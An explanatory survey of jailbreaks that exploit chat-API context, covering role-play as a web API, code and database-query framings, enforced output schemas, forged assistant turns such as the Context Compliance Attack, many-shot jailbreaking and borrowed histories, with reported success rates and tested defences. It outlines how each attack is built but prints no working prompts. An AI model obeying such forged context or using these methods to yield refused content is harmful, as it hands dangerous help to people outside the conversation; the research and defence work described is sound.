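# Jailbreaking chat models through injected web API context: the attacks and the defences

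## How a chat API request becomes what the model reads

A chat model is a language model trained to hold conversations and to refuse certain harmful requests. People use chat models through websites like ChatGPT, while software uses them through a chat API, a web interface that takes in a conversation and returns the next reply. Most chat APIs are stateless, meaning they don't store the conversation between requests, so the caller (the program making the request, or the person running it) resends the whole conversation each time. This includes the model's own earlier replies, which the caller can usually change before sending.

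Jailbreaking through injected context exploits this arrangement. The attacker alters the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next token (a word or piece of a word), and leaves the model itself unchanged. One way is to add a forged turn, a message under the assistant's name that the assistant never produced. This can work because of how a request becomes model input.

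### From a list of messages to one sequence

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, contains a conversation short enough to follow all the way through. A user greets the model, the model greets the user back, and the user asks it to describe large language models. The API receives this as two separate requests. The first holds one message, the greeting. The second holds three: the greeting again, the model's reply, which the caller has copied back in, and the new question. The first request comes to 12 input tokens and the second to 30, because the model processes the old messages again along with the new one. (Twelve is a lot for a two-word greeting; the surplus is presumably formatting.)

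Each message has a role, which labels who it is from. The usual roles are system, for standing instructions from whoever built the application; user; assistant, for the model; and tool, for the output of a program the model called, such as a search. Google's *Manage application history* calls the assistant's role "model", and OpenAI has a separate "developer" role for the application's builder. The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, defined assistant messages as those "sampled from the language model". The same draft let the application set the role, so the definition describes what an assistant message should be, but the sender decides which messages get the label. Anthropic says openly that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that developers can write them. The guide's author typed in the model's greeting in the second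 request.

Before the model reads the list of messages, a chat template, a fixed format particular to each model, turns it into a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running language models, shows the result for another three-message chat. Each message starts with a marker and the name of its role, followed by the text and a closing marker. After the last user message, the template adds another opening marker and the assistant's role, with no text after them. The model continues from there, and the continuation is the reply. If a developer leaves out that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

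These markers are special tokens, which are reserved for showing where a message starts or ends and whose it is. Hugging Face compares two chat models that were built from the same base model but use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse. API callers rarely see the markers. OpenAI has published the format for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Anyone can run these models and control their whole input because their parameters are public, but people who use them through an API can leave the formatting to the provider.

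At each step the model computes a probability for the next token given all the tokens before it, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Those earlier tokens include the system prompt, the user's question and any earlier replies, genuine or forged. In the standard design no other input records who really wrote each token, so the model can only infer this from the markers and the wording. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that chat models therefore cannot separate the conversation's history from the user's current input. It also concludes that text in a merely similar format can pass for history, because the models learned the format from examples and do not parse it strictly.

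### What the caller controls

Nearly everything in that sequence comes from the caller. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the prompt is assembled for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt begins with a system message, the tool definitions and the developer's instructions. The server sets their order but writes only the system message. The client, which is the program on the user's machine, supplies the tool definitions, the instructions and the whole conversation that follows. When the model calls a tool, Codex commonly runs it on the user's machine and adds the call and the tool's output to the next request, so a dishonest client could invent both. Claude's API gives the caller similar control, because Anthropic's recent models let developers insert system messages partway through a conversation with the same authority as the system prompt at the top.

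The main exception is the reasoning block, the record of a model's reasoning before its answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both encrypt it before sending it to the client. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, when the client sends the block back, the server verifies that Claude generated it. Ordinary assistant text has no such proof of origin, although on some newer Claude models the check on a reasoning block also covers the messages before it.

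According to Wei and colleagues, an API caller can specify the chat history directly, whereas a website user can only fill in the message field for the current turn. The website stores the history and assembles the model's input itself.

| Part of the context | Through a stateless API | On a chat website |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The caller writes it; the provider may add its own | The site's operator writes it |
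| Tool definitions | The caller writes them | The operator writes them |
| Earlier user messages | The caller sends them, edited or not | The site keeps them as the user sent them |
| Earlier assistant messages | The caller sends them, genuine or not | The site keeps them as the model wrote them |
| Tool results | The caller sends them, except for tools the provider runs | The site collects them |
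| Reasoning blocks | The caller returns them; the provider may verify them | The site handles them |
| Chat template and special tokens | The provider applies them | The provider applies them |

Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* exempts ChatGPT and Microsoft's own Copilot from the Context Compliance Attack, its name for adding an invented assistant reply to the history, because both products keep conversations on their servers. The exemption covers only that attack. A website user's message still ends up in the same token sequence as everything else, so the user can try to write text that looks like history, even where the provider rejects special tokens in user text. A company may also build a chat page on a stateless API and let the visitor's browser hold the conversation. If the company's server forwards whatever the browser sends, the visitor has much of an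 API caller's power.

### Why the history stays with the caller

Chat APIs are designed this way because language models work by continuing text. Coffey and Mital (2025) recount in *Why we built the Responses API* that OpenAI's first API took a piece of text and continued it. After the company began training models to converse, it built a second API that added the roles. The model still continued a text, but the parts of that text were now labelled.

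One reason Microsoft gives for sending the conversation history with every request is scalability, because any free server can then answer without looking up a session. Bolin gives privacy as another reason. Some OpenAI customers have an agreement that the company will retain none of their data, and storing their conversations would conflict with it. This is one reason Codex sends the full conversation each time, even though OpenAI's API can store it.

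The caller resends the earlier conversation with every request. If each of n turns adds about L tokens, the caller sends L + 2L + … + nL = Ln(n+1)/2 tokens in total, so the traffic grows with the square of the conversation's length. Bolin considers this tolerable because running the model generally costs far more than sending text over a network, and because the provider can reuse earlier computation when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as the last one. This reuse gives honest callers a financial reason to leave the history unchanged, but it does little to deter someone who sends a single doctored request.

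Providers have begun to offer to store conversation history for the caller. In OpenAI's newer API, a caller can point to a previous response, which the company stores for 30 days by default, or attach a request to a lasting conversation object. Anthropic has a trial feature in which the server keeps a thread and the caller sends only new messages; a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Neither option changes what the model reads, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input. Both companies still accept a full history from the caller, so callers don't have to use these options.

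If API providers refused conversation history supplied by the caller, they would break a lot of legitimate software. A developer who wants answers in a certain style can write a few example exchanges, each with a question and an ideal reply, and place them before the real question. A tester can start a model from the same point in a conversation a hundred times, which is faster than recreating the conversation each time and makes the results comparable. An application that switches from one provider's model to another's sends the second model replies that the first one wrote.

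Long conversations need editing too, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote a summary that became the new input. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* recommends that developers do something similar, restarting the conversation from a single user message that contains a summary and the next instruction. In each of these cases, the model reads a history that differs from what actually happened. A rule that every assistant message must be word for word what the model produced would block forged messages, but it would also block the worked examples that developers write.

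### Two different attackers

In the first kind of attack, the caller and the attacker are the same person. They have their own account, or their own copy of an open-weight model, and want something the model should refuse to provide. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey users and developers except where their instructions fall into particular categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer. The jailbreaker is allowed to instruct the model, but not for this purpose, and the people at risk are mostly outside the conversation.

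In the second kind of attack, someone plants text in a web page, an email or a file, and the victim's assistant reads it while doing a task for them. This is prompt injection, in which a model obeys untrusted text as if it came from someone entitled to instruct it. OpenAI addresses this by ranking sources of instructions by authority, with the platform's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Under the 2024 draft of its Model Spec, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models were to treat instructions within quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information and not follow them, unless someone explicitly said otherwise in unquoted text.

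The same fake exchange between user and assistant can appear in a jailbreaker's own request or in a document that someone else's assistant will open, but the two attacks need different defences. If a provider could verify that a conversation's history is exactly what passed between caller and model, callers could no longer rewrite the assistant's replies. A poisoned web page would still get through, because the client really did fetch it and passed it on unchanged. Teaching a model to distrust tool outputs helps with the web page but gives no protection against a caller who writes in the assistant's name.

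A forged assistant message is more likely to influence the model through prediction than through the authority of its role. The model is continuing a conversation in which it appears to have already consented, and a reply that fits the earlier messages is more probable. The message has hardly any authority to give orders, because the assistant comes last in Bolin's order of priority for OpenAI's roles, below system, developer and user.

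### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report a jailbreak's strength as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. An attack that works on 60 of 100 requests has a rate of 60%, but that figure depends as much on the stated rule for judging success as on the attack.

An attack's reported success rate depends partly on the number of attempts. In its test of the Context Compliance Attack, Microsoft ran each task up to five times on each model and counted a success if any run worked. If an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding on a single try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. One study could therefore correctly report 20% and another 67% for the same attack on the same model.

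The reported success rate depends on how the outputs are judged. Microsoft's staff checked them by hand. An automatic judge may look only for common refusal phrases, in which case it will count a vague or useless reply as a success. A stricter one may check whether the answer would help someone do harm. The rate also depends on which requests are tested. Microsoft's tables list ten tasks (eleven in the text), including profanity and fictional violence as well as weapons and drugs. Each task therefore shifts a model's score by ten percentage points, and a mild one counts as much as a grave one.

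A success rate also needs a baseline, since some models answer some harmful requests without any attack. For all these reasons, rates of 90% in one paper and 60% in another do not establish which attack is stronger. The reliable comparisons are within a single study, where the same judge scores the same requests on the same model, with and without the attack.

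## Prompts that ask the model to act as a web API

Jaehyuk Lim used the phrase "web API context injection" in the title of a short post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, in October 2024. The post drew little attention, with four points and no comments listed in *Jailbreaking (AIs)*, GreaterWrong's index of forum posts on the subject. Lim told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to imitate an API endpoint, an address where a web server accepts requests and returns data. The models had to reply in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data so that programs can read it. Lim reported that they gave step-by-step answers to requests they would normally refuse, in areas such as drug synthesis and car theft.

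Despite the name, Lim's attack uses an ordinary user message, correctly labelled as the user's, to describe a technical setting that doesn't exist. Microsoft's Context Compliance Attack includes an invented assistant reply, but Lim's prompt doesn't, so a visitor to a chat website could send it as easily as an API caller could. The model isn't connected to a web server and only has to write what one might return.

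Lim's evidence is thin. Lim withheld the working prompt and published a caricature of it that doesn't work, so other people can't repeat the test. The post contains a few partly masked answers but no success rate or count of failed attempts. It also has no control condition in which the models received the same requests without the API setting. Lim found that the drug-synthesis answers resembled each other but didn't check whether the chemistry was right, and a model can make the same mistake every time. Claude's answers also changed when Lim slightly rephrased certain keywords, so the wording may have mattered as much as the API setting.

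### Lim's three explanations

One of Lim's explanations is that models can't always tell genuine system instructions from text an attacker has injected. This may be true of forged turns, but it isn't needed here, because a model could correctly treat Lim's message as the user's and answer it anyway. The explanation better fits Policy Puppetry, in which a user disguises instructions as a policy or configuration file. *PICO* (2025), a proposal for isolating trusted prompts, describes how such a file can get past keyword filters and simple safety training because it looks like a system policy, but gives no success rate.

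Lim also suggests that the API setting gets requests past keyword filters. But the request in the caricature stays in plain words, so a filter would find the same keywords with or without the API setting. Lim didn't try to distinguish the provider's filters from the model's own refusals, which is hard to do from outside. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, sent GPT-4o 520 harmful requests with no attack, and about 94% of the replies were short, near-identical refusals. They attribute these to an external filter, but a model trained on similar refusals could produce them too.

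The remaining explanation is that models generalize from their training, so they may respond to a prompt that resembles a legitimate programming task without recognizing that the answer is harmful. This is the most promising of the three explanations, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had proposed a more precise version the year before.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Suppose a company trains a model never to reveal how novels end, and a user asks it for a table of ten novels with a column for the ending and no empty cells. The model's training to follow instructions favours filling in the column, while its training on spoilers favours leaving it blank. A prompt can exploit this conflict by making a refusal look like a failure to follow instructions.

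The second is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Suppose all the company's training examples about spoilers were questions in ordinary English, and a user asks in Morse code how a story ends. The model can answer because it learned Morse code from the much larger body of text in its general training, but it has never seen an example of declining such a question.

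A demand for JSON could exploit either weakness. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt list unusual output formats such as JSON under mismatched generalization. They also treat dictating a style as a case of competing objectives, because the model's usual refusals don't fit the style. They tested a JSON style instruction on only 32 harmful requests. With it, GPT-4 answered 11 (34%) instead of 1 (3%), and Claude v1.3 answered 3 (9%) instead of none. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any that were on topic, whether or not they were accurate. This is close to a test of Lim's prompt without the claim about a web server, although on models from 2023.

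Other tests in the paper support each failure mode separately. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests when told to avoid the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those instructions were reversed, as competing objectives would predict. Writing both request and answer in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 but only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, so a model can become vulnerable by gaining an ability. Combining techniques worked best, and one combination of several of them succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4. Lim's prompt also combines techniques, using a claimed setting, a required format and a set number of steps.

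The researchers had no access to the models' internals or training data, and they present both failure modes as hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes them as hypotheses and says the reasons safeguards fail are not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalization and adds the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together.

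### Requests written as code and database queries

If safety training generalizes poorly, harmful requests should succeed more often the less they look like ordinary language. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by turning 520 harmful requests into code-completion tasks for eight models. Across three versions, each further from a normal sentence than the last, average success rose from 51% to 68% to 78%. Success rose from 22% to 80% on GPT-4 but fell from 94% to 84% on GPT-3.5, and the researchers found that weaker models often misunderstood the most scrambled version. Changing the programming language from Python to Go, which is less common in training data, raised success on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%.

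In *Making Them a Malicious Database*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recast requests as database queries, web addresses and statements in programming languages. They counted an attack as successful only when GPT-4, as judge, gave the answer the highest of five harmfulness scores. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 91% of requests with the most effective single style and 96% with no restriction on style. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, gave harmful answers to half of a smaller set of 50 requests. Reasoning may therefore help a model resist the attack, although o1 differs from GPT-4o in other ways. Size didn't help, as the attack succeeded on 93% of requests with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 89% with the 8-billion-parameter version.

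The same researchers tried several defences on the set of 50. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered the attack's success rate on one version of GPT-4 from 92% to 72%, and randomly altering its characters barely helped. Telling the model to restate the query in ordinary language and then answer the restated version worked much better. This cut the success rate from 92% to 28% on the same version of GPT-4, from 100% to 36% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and from 86% to 34% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 82% to 76% on GPT-3.5. The results for the first three models are good evidence of mismatched generalization, because these models refused many more requests after restating them in the kind of language that safety training covers.

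Unfamiliar language can't be the whole explanation, though, because *BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) left the harmful request in plain words. It showed the model harmless code and asked what the code would print, so that the harmful material appeared as part of the imagined output. Lim's prompt also asks for the output of an imaginary program, but *BreakFun* limits its claims to code that could run, and excludes JSON on its own.

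BreakFun succeeded on average 89% of the time across 13 models, counting an attempt as a success only if the model did not refuse and gave usable detail. The average for the API models was about 78%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two models Lim used, had by far the lowest rate at 25%. The researchers also reran CodeAttack with the same requests and judge. Against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, CodeAttack succeeded at most 9% of the time and BreakFun 96% of the time, so resistance to one code-based attack is a poor guide to resistance to another.

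### How much the format itself contributes

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas removed one part of the prompt at a time and retested three open-weight models to find out which part mattered. The full prompt succeeded 94% of the time. It succeeded 86% of the time without its friendly introduction, but only 35% without the code that defined the output's structure. If Lim's prompt works in a similar way, the demand for structured data may contribute more to its success than the story about a web server, but Lim didn't test the two separately.

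The code also made the harm harder for other models to spot. Three small models acting as safety judges flagged 50% to 70% of the attack prompts. When they first had to copy out all the readable text and judge each piece, they flagged 87% to 100%. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas call this method a diagnostic probe, not a defence, because they used it to study the effect of the code and didn't test it against attackers who try to evade it. They also didn't try it on harmless prompts with similarly large data structures, where they think false alarms are most likely.

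*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of format more directly. It studied agents, models that can call external tools, so the technical setting was real. An agent's context describes each tool, usually with a schema, which is a structured definition of the data the tool accepts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent.

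Earlier research had found that a model's internal activity differs in a consistent direction between harmful and harmless requests, and that pushing the activity along this direction can cause or suppress refusals. Pan and colleagues next scored each request by how far its activity lay along that direction: s = h · r / ‖r‖, where h is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and r is the direction. They measured how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

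| What the model reads with the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat prompt | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Agent prompt with tools described in a schema | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent prompt with the same tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent prompt with a schema of meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Rewriting the schema as plain text recovered much of the lost separation, while replacing its words with nonsense made little difference. A chat prompt of similar length scored close to the original, so length wasn't the cause. When Pan and colleagues shifted the model's activity in the opposite direction to the change the schema produced, the model refused more often. They suggest that a schema may become a cue to act because training on tool use repeatedly pairs schemas with action. If so, the two failure modes overlap,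 because the model has learned a habit that competes with refusal and hasn't learned to refuse in that format.

The SafeKeep defence has the model judge each request with the tools described in plain text, then uses the original schema to carry out approved requests. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. A similar check that kept the schema during the judgement was less effective, so adding a check doesn't explain all of the improvement.

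### When the API enforces the format

A prompt like Lim's can only ask for JSON, and the model can still write a refusal instead. Many APIs offer structured output, in which the caller supplies a schema and the server makes the reply follow it. The model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the token's probability is proportional to eᶻ. The server sets the score of any token that would break the schema to −∞, which makes its probability zero. If the schema has no place for a refusal, the model can't write one, however strongly its training favours refusing.

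Safety training may not prepare a model for this situation. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026), the training usually teaches a model to prefer a refusal in ordinary language over a harmful answer, which leaves open how it should behave when it can output only code. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) finds a similar problem with multiple-choice questions whose options are all unsafe, and recommends adding an option to refuse or to pass the question to a person. In a pilot, training on refusals in this format at first made the model refuse many harmless questions.

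Zhang and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker writes the schema. Without an attack, between 1% and 34% of harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded, depending on which of five test sets was used. Their simpler attack placed the harmful request in the schema and raised the rate to at least 96% on every set. A filter that checked the schema stopped most of these attempts, cutting the success rate on one set from 100% to 3.4%. A second attack divided the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither looked harmful alone. This attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a check and 75.8% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o checked both parts together.

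With only the schema filter, the divided attack succeeded on 90% to 94% of requests with GPT-5 and on 97% to 98% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the newest commercial models tested in the code, query and output-schema experiments above, but OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones. Zhang and colleagues left out Anthropic's models because the company's public API didn't offer this kind of enforced schema when they ran their tests.

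## Forged conversation history sent through the API

An enforced schema restricts what the model can write next. A caller can also forge earlier assistant messages and send them through a stateless API, so that the model appears to have written them.

*Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) explains these attacks in terms of probability. Let x be the user's latest message, y a possible answer, and H and H′ two different conversation histories. In general, P(y | H, x) ≠ P(y | H′, x), so the same message can get a different answer after a different history. Ordinary follow-up questions depend on this. A jailbreaker looks for a history that makes a harmful answer more likely than a refusal.

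An attacker can forge a history by removing the model's refusals and warnings from a real conversation. *GRAF* (2025) argues that refusals and safety warnings in the history make later refusals more likely. Its attack discards any exchange in which the model refused, then uses a second model to remove warnings from the remaining answers and add new introductions and summaries.

Inventing a reply doesn't always help the attacker much. In *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024), the attacker splits a harmful question into pieces and sends them one at a time. Models sometimes refused after the last piece, and replacing that refusal with a made-up reply that invited the user to go ahead raised success only slightly. The made-up reply didn't mention the harmful subject or agree to anything in particular, which may be why it added so little.

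### The Context Compliance Attack

Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem described the Context Compliance Attack for Microsoft in March 2025. The caller sends a conversation of three messages. In the first, the user raises a sensitive topic. The second is a forged assistant message, which contains a brief comment on the topic, an expression of willingness to go further, and a yes-or-no question offering the specific material the attacker wants. In the third, the user accepts.

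The harmful request is now in the assistant's message, phrased as an offer, and the user's last message is only a yes. To refuse, the model would have to withdraw an offer it appears to have just made. Microsoft notes that many systems focus their safety training on the user's immediate input and accept the history with little checking.

The attack does not require a search for effective wording. Microsoft has built it into PyRIT, its open-source toolkit for testing AI systems. Russinovich and Salem tried it on 11 tasks, each from a different category of harm, and counted a task as completed if any of five trials produced the restricted content. Microsoft's blog post about the attack gives results for 20 models on 10 of the tasks.

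| Model | Tasks completed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 6 |
| Phi-4, o1 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 8 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B, QwQ 32B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B, Yi 1.5 9B, Yi 1.5 34B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2 Flash | 10 |

Leaving out the two Llama 2 models, the attack succeeded on 162 of 180 combinations of model and task, or 90%. (This counts one Phi-4 result that Microsoft put in brackets without explaining why.)

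Because of the any-of-five rule, the table doesn't show whether a task worked once or every time. The paper gives no counts, but it reports that most tasks succeeded on the first trial, so the success rate per trial was probably high in most cases. The task involving sexual content needed up to five trials on some models. The rule makes the Llama 2 result more convincing, since neither model produced the restricted content in any of its 55 trials.

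Neither the paper nor the post reports how the models responded to the same tasks without the forged message. This matters most for the mild tasks, because many models will write a fight scene or a rant full of swearing when a user asks. The missing comparison also makes Llama 2's result hard to interpret, because the Llama 2 models may resist forged history in particular or may refuse almost anything on a sensitive subject. Microsoft does not explain the result. Both of the later Llama 3.1 models completed all ten tasks.

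The tables in the paper and the post also differ. The post adds two models, QwQ 32B and Gemma 3 27B, and omits a task about sexual violence. In the paper, the attack fails to get instructions for explosives from GPT-4.5, o3-mini or o1, but in the post it succeeds with all three. The results for fraud and malicious software on o3-mini are also swapped. Deleting the explosives column from the paper's table instead of the sexual-violence column gives exactly the post's results for GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, so an editing mistake seems likely. Going by the paper, each of these three OpenAI models would complete one task fewer than in the table above. That hardly changes the overall result, but the discrepancies make the results on individual tasks less trustworthy.

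Russinovich and Salem also observed that once a model had given restricted information on one topic, it became more willing to discuss related ones, though they didn't measure this. They propose keeping the history on the provider's server or signing it cryptographically.

### How much the assistant's label adds

Microsoft's test can't separate the effect of labelling text as the assistant's from the effect of the text itself. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two effects using longer forged dialogues.

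A small model writes each dialogue so that the harmful request looks like the natural next step, for example in diagnosing why a process failed. The attacker sends the whole dialogue to the target in one API call. A judge model scores the answer from 0 for a full refusal to 5 for a detailed guide that a novice could follow. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could carry out with a little more research. The small model uses the score and the judge's reasons to write the next dialogue, for up to 100 attempts per request. The researchers used 50 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful test tasks.

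They then sent the same material to four open-weight models in three forms. The table gives the average success rates.

| What the target model received | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The final request alone | 37.5% | 9.0% |
| The whole dialogue in a single user message | 73.5% | 29.0% |
| The dialogue as separate user and assistant messages | 97.5% | 90.0% |

The dialogue nearly doubled the rate of scores of 4 or 5 even when all of it carried the user's label, so much of the effect comes from the text. For fully detailed answers, the assistant's label made the bigger difference. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure is what makes the attack work. But their search had selected these dialogues because they worked as separate messages, and almost any change to a prompt selected this way is likely to make it less successful. A fairer comparison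 would include a separate search for the best single message.

The paper's baselines are also inconsistent. Direct requests to gpt-oss-120b never succeeded in the main experiment but succeeded 48% of the time in this comparison. One possible reason is that each dialogue ends with a reworded request, which may sound milder than HarmBench's original.

As in Microsoft's test, the number of attempts has a large effect. Against gpt-oss-120b, the search scored 4 or 5 on 40% of requests within 10 attempts, 74% within 50 and 90% within 100. Against Qwen3 8B, it reached 100% within 10 attempts.

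### Results on newer models

All the models in Microsoft's test date from March 2025 or earlier. *ContextualJailbreak* is the closest thing to a retest on 2026 models, although its dialogues are more elaborate than Microsoft's. It tested 40 dialogues that had scored 5 against gpt-oss-120b, unchanged, on five commercial models.

| Model | Scored 4 or 5, out of 40 | Scored 5 | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
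| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | 25 |

Forged history therefore still worked on some widely used models long after Microsoft publicized the problem. Most of the successful answers scored 4, so the dialogues usually lost some of their effect on a model they weren't written for. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, which had itself given harmful answers to all 40 dialogues, and no human checked its scores. The researchers didn't report how these commercial models answered the requests without the dialogues.

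The low rates on Claude measure how well attacks on another model transfer to it. An attacker who revised the dialogues after seeing Claude's replies might do better. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the gap between providers to differences in safety training, but they could see only the models' replies, and a separate filter could also have produced the refusals.

Other tests have found similarly large differences between models. *Automating Deception* (2025) compared multi-turn attacks with and without the conversation history. On requests about illegal activities, the history raised the success rate on GPT-4o mini from 0.7% to 33.5%. The success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed close to zero either way, and the history made attacks seeking offensive content less successful on GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Flash's much worse result in *ContextualJailbreak* may be due to the attack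 as much as to the model.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Instead of writing a persuasive dialogue, an attacker can send a large number of forged exchanges. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled the context with hundreds of these exchanges, or shots, each pairing a harmful question with an assistant reply that answers it, and put the attacker's real question last. They had a model without safety training write the exchanges, shuffled them, and sent them all in a single request. Like the Context Compliance Attack, the basic version needs an API. It also needs a large context window, which became available during 2023 as the maximum size grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

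On Claude 2.0, the attack had no effect with 5 exchanges and worked consistently with 256. For requests about weapons, disinformation and similar subjects, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 exchanges were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give malevolent answers to a yes-or-no personality test. This shows that Llama 2 70B is not immune to forged history, even though it resisted the Context Compliance Attack. However, a personality test is much milder than most of Microsoft's tasks.

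The forged exchanges don't have to cover the subject of the final question. Forged answers about discrimination alone didn't make Claude 2.0 answer questions about deception, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as forged answers about deception. An attacker can therefore ask for information they couldn't have written into the examples.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law:

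−E[log P(harmful answer | n exchanges)] = C · n⁻ᵅ + K

The left side is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, averaged over test questions. It falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how fast further exchanges lower the left side, and K is the limit it can't fall below, however many exchanges are added.

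As an invented example, let C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and treat the average as if it described a single answer. With one forged exchange, the probability of the harmful answer is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. With 16 exchanges it's e⁻², or about 14%, and with 256 it's about 61%. An attack can therefore look harmless in a short test and succeed in a longer one. By measuring log-probabilities, researchers can detect the trend before the model produces a harmful answer.

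In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context without any change to its parameters. Anil and colleagues found that it follows the same kind of power law on ordinary tests of logic, trivia and common sense. They suspect that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same internal mechanisms. If so, removing the vulnerability could damage that useful ability. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 learned faster from the examples and were easier to jailbreak this way.

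#### The mitigations they tested

General safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start by raising C, but it didn't reduce α. If C were doubled to 16 in the invented example, the attacker could still reach a probability of 14%, but would need 64 exchanges instead of 16.

Anil and colleagues then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten forged exchanges. They tried both supervised learning, in which the model imitates harmless replies, and reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the replies and penalizes harmful ones. Both methods raised C again and left α almost unchanged. K also changed little, so there was still no useful limit on what a long enough prompt could achieve. The researchers accept that raising C might be enough where a provider limits context length. But an attacker can partly offset this defence by combining techniques,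 as adding a prompt based on competing objectives increased the probability of a harmful answer at every length tested.

A provider might try to detect the attack by looking for long runs of user and assistant labels, so the researchers swapped the two labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes left α about the same and, if anything, seemed to make the attack more effective, perhaps because the safety training had covered the usual labels better.

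Adding text to the prompt as a defence gave mixed results. With 205 forged exchanges about deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the success rate only to 54%, while putting warnings about jailbreaking before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. The warnings were by far the most successful mitigation, but Anil and colleagues didn't measure how they affect ordinary use.

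### Borrowing a history from another model

Many-shot jailbreaking relies on a large number of examples. *CHASE* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used one short conversation about the exact request the target was meant to answer. The researchers obtained this conversation by jailbreaking another, more vulnerable model, then presented it to the target as if it were the target's own.

For the first stage, the researchers compared eight models and chose Qwen1.5 72B, which complied most often. They framed each harmful request as part of a research project, a novel or a game, and approached the harmful part gradually over four questions. They generated six conversations per request and kept those that GPT-4 judged harmful. For the second stage, they put one conversation at a time into the target model's history and added a fixed final message. It asked for more detail without naming the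 harmful subject, and told the model not to refuse or discuss ethics.

Hao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, a separate classifier and at least three of five human reviewers all rated the answer harmful. Asking the 520 test requests directly succeeded at most 1.3% of the time on any of the seven target models. With a history supplied by another model, the success rate was 98.3% on GPT-3.5, 95.8% on GPT-4, 95.2% on GPT-4o and 81.0% on Llama 3.2 3B, the most resistant target. The attack took two or three queries to the target on average. Resistance didn't depend on size alone, since Llama 3.2 3B is far smaller than the model that supplied the histories.

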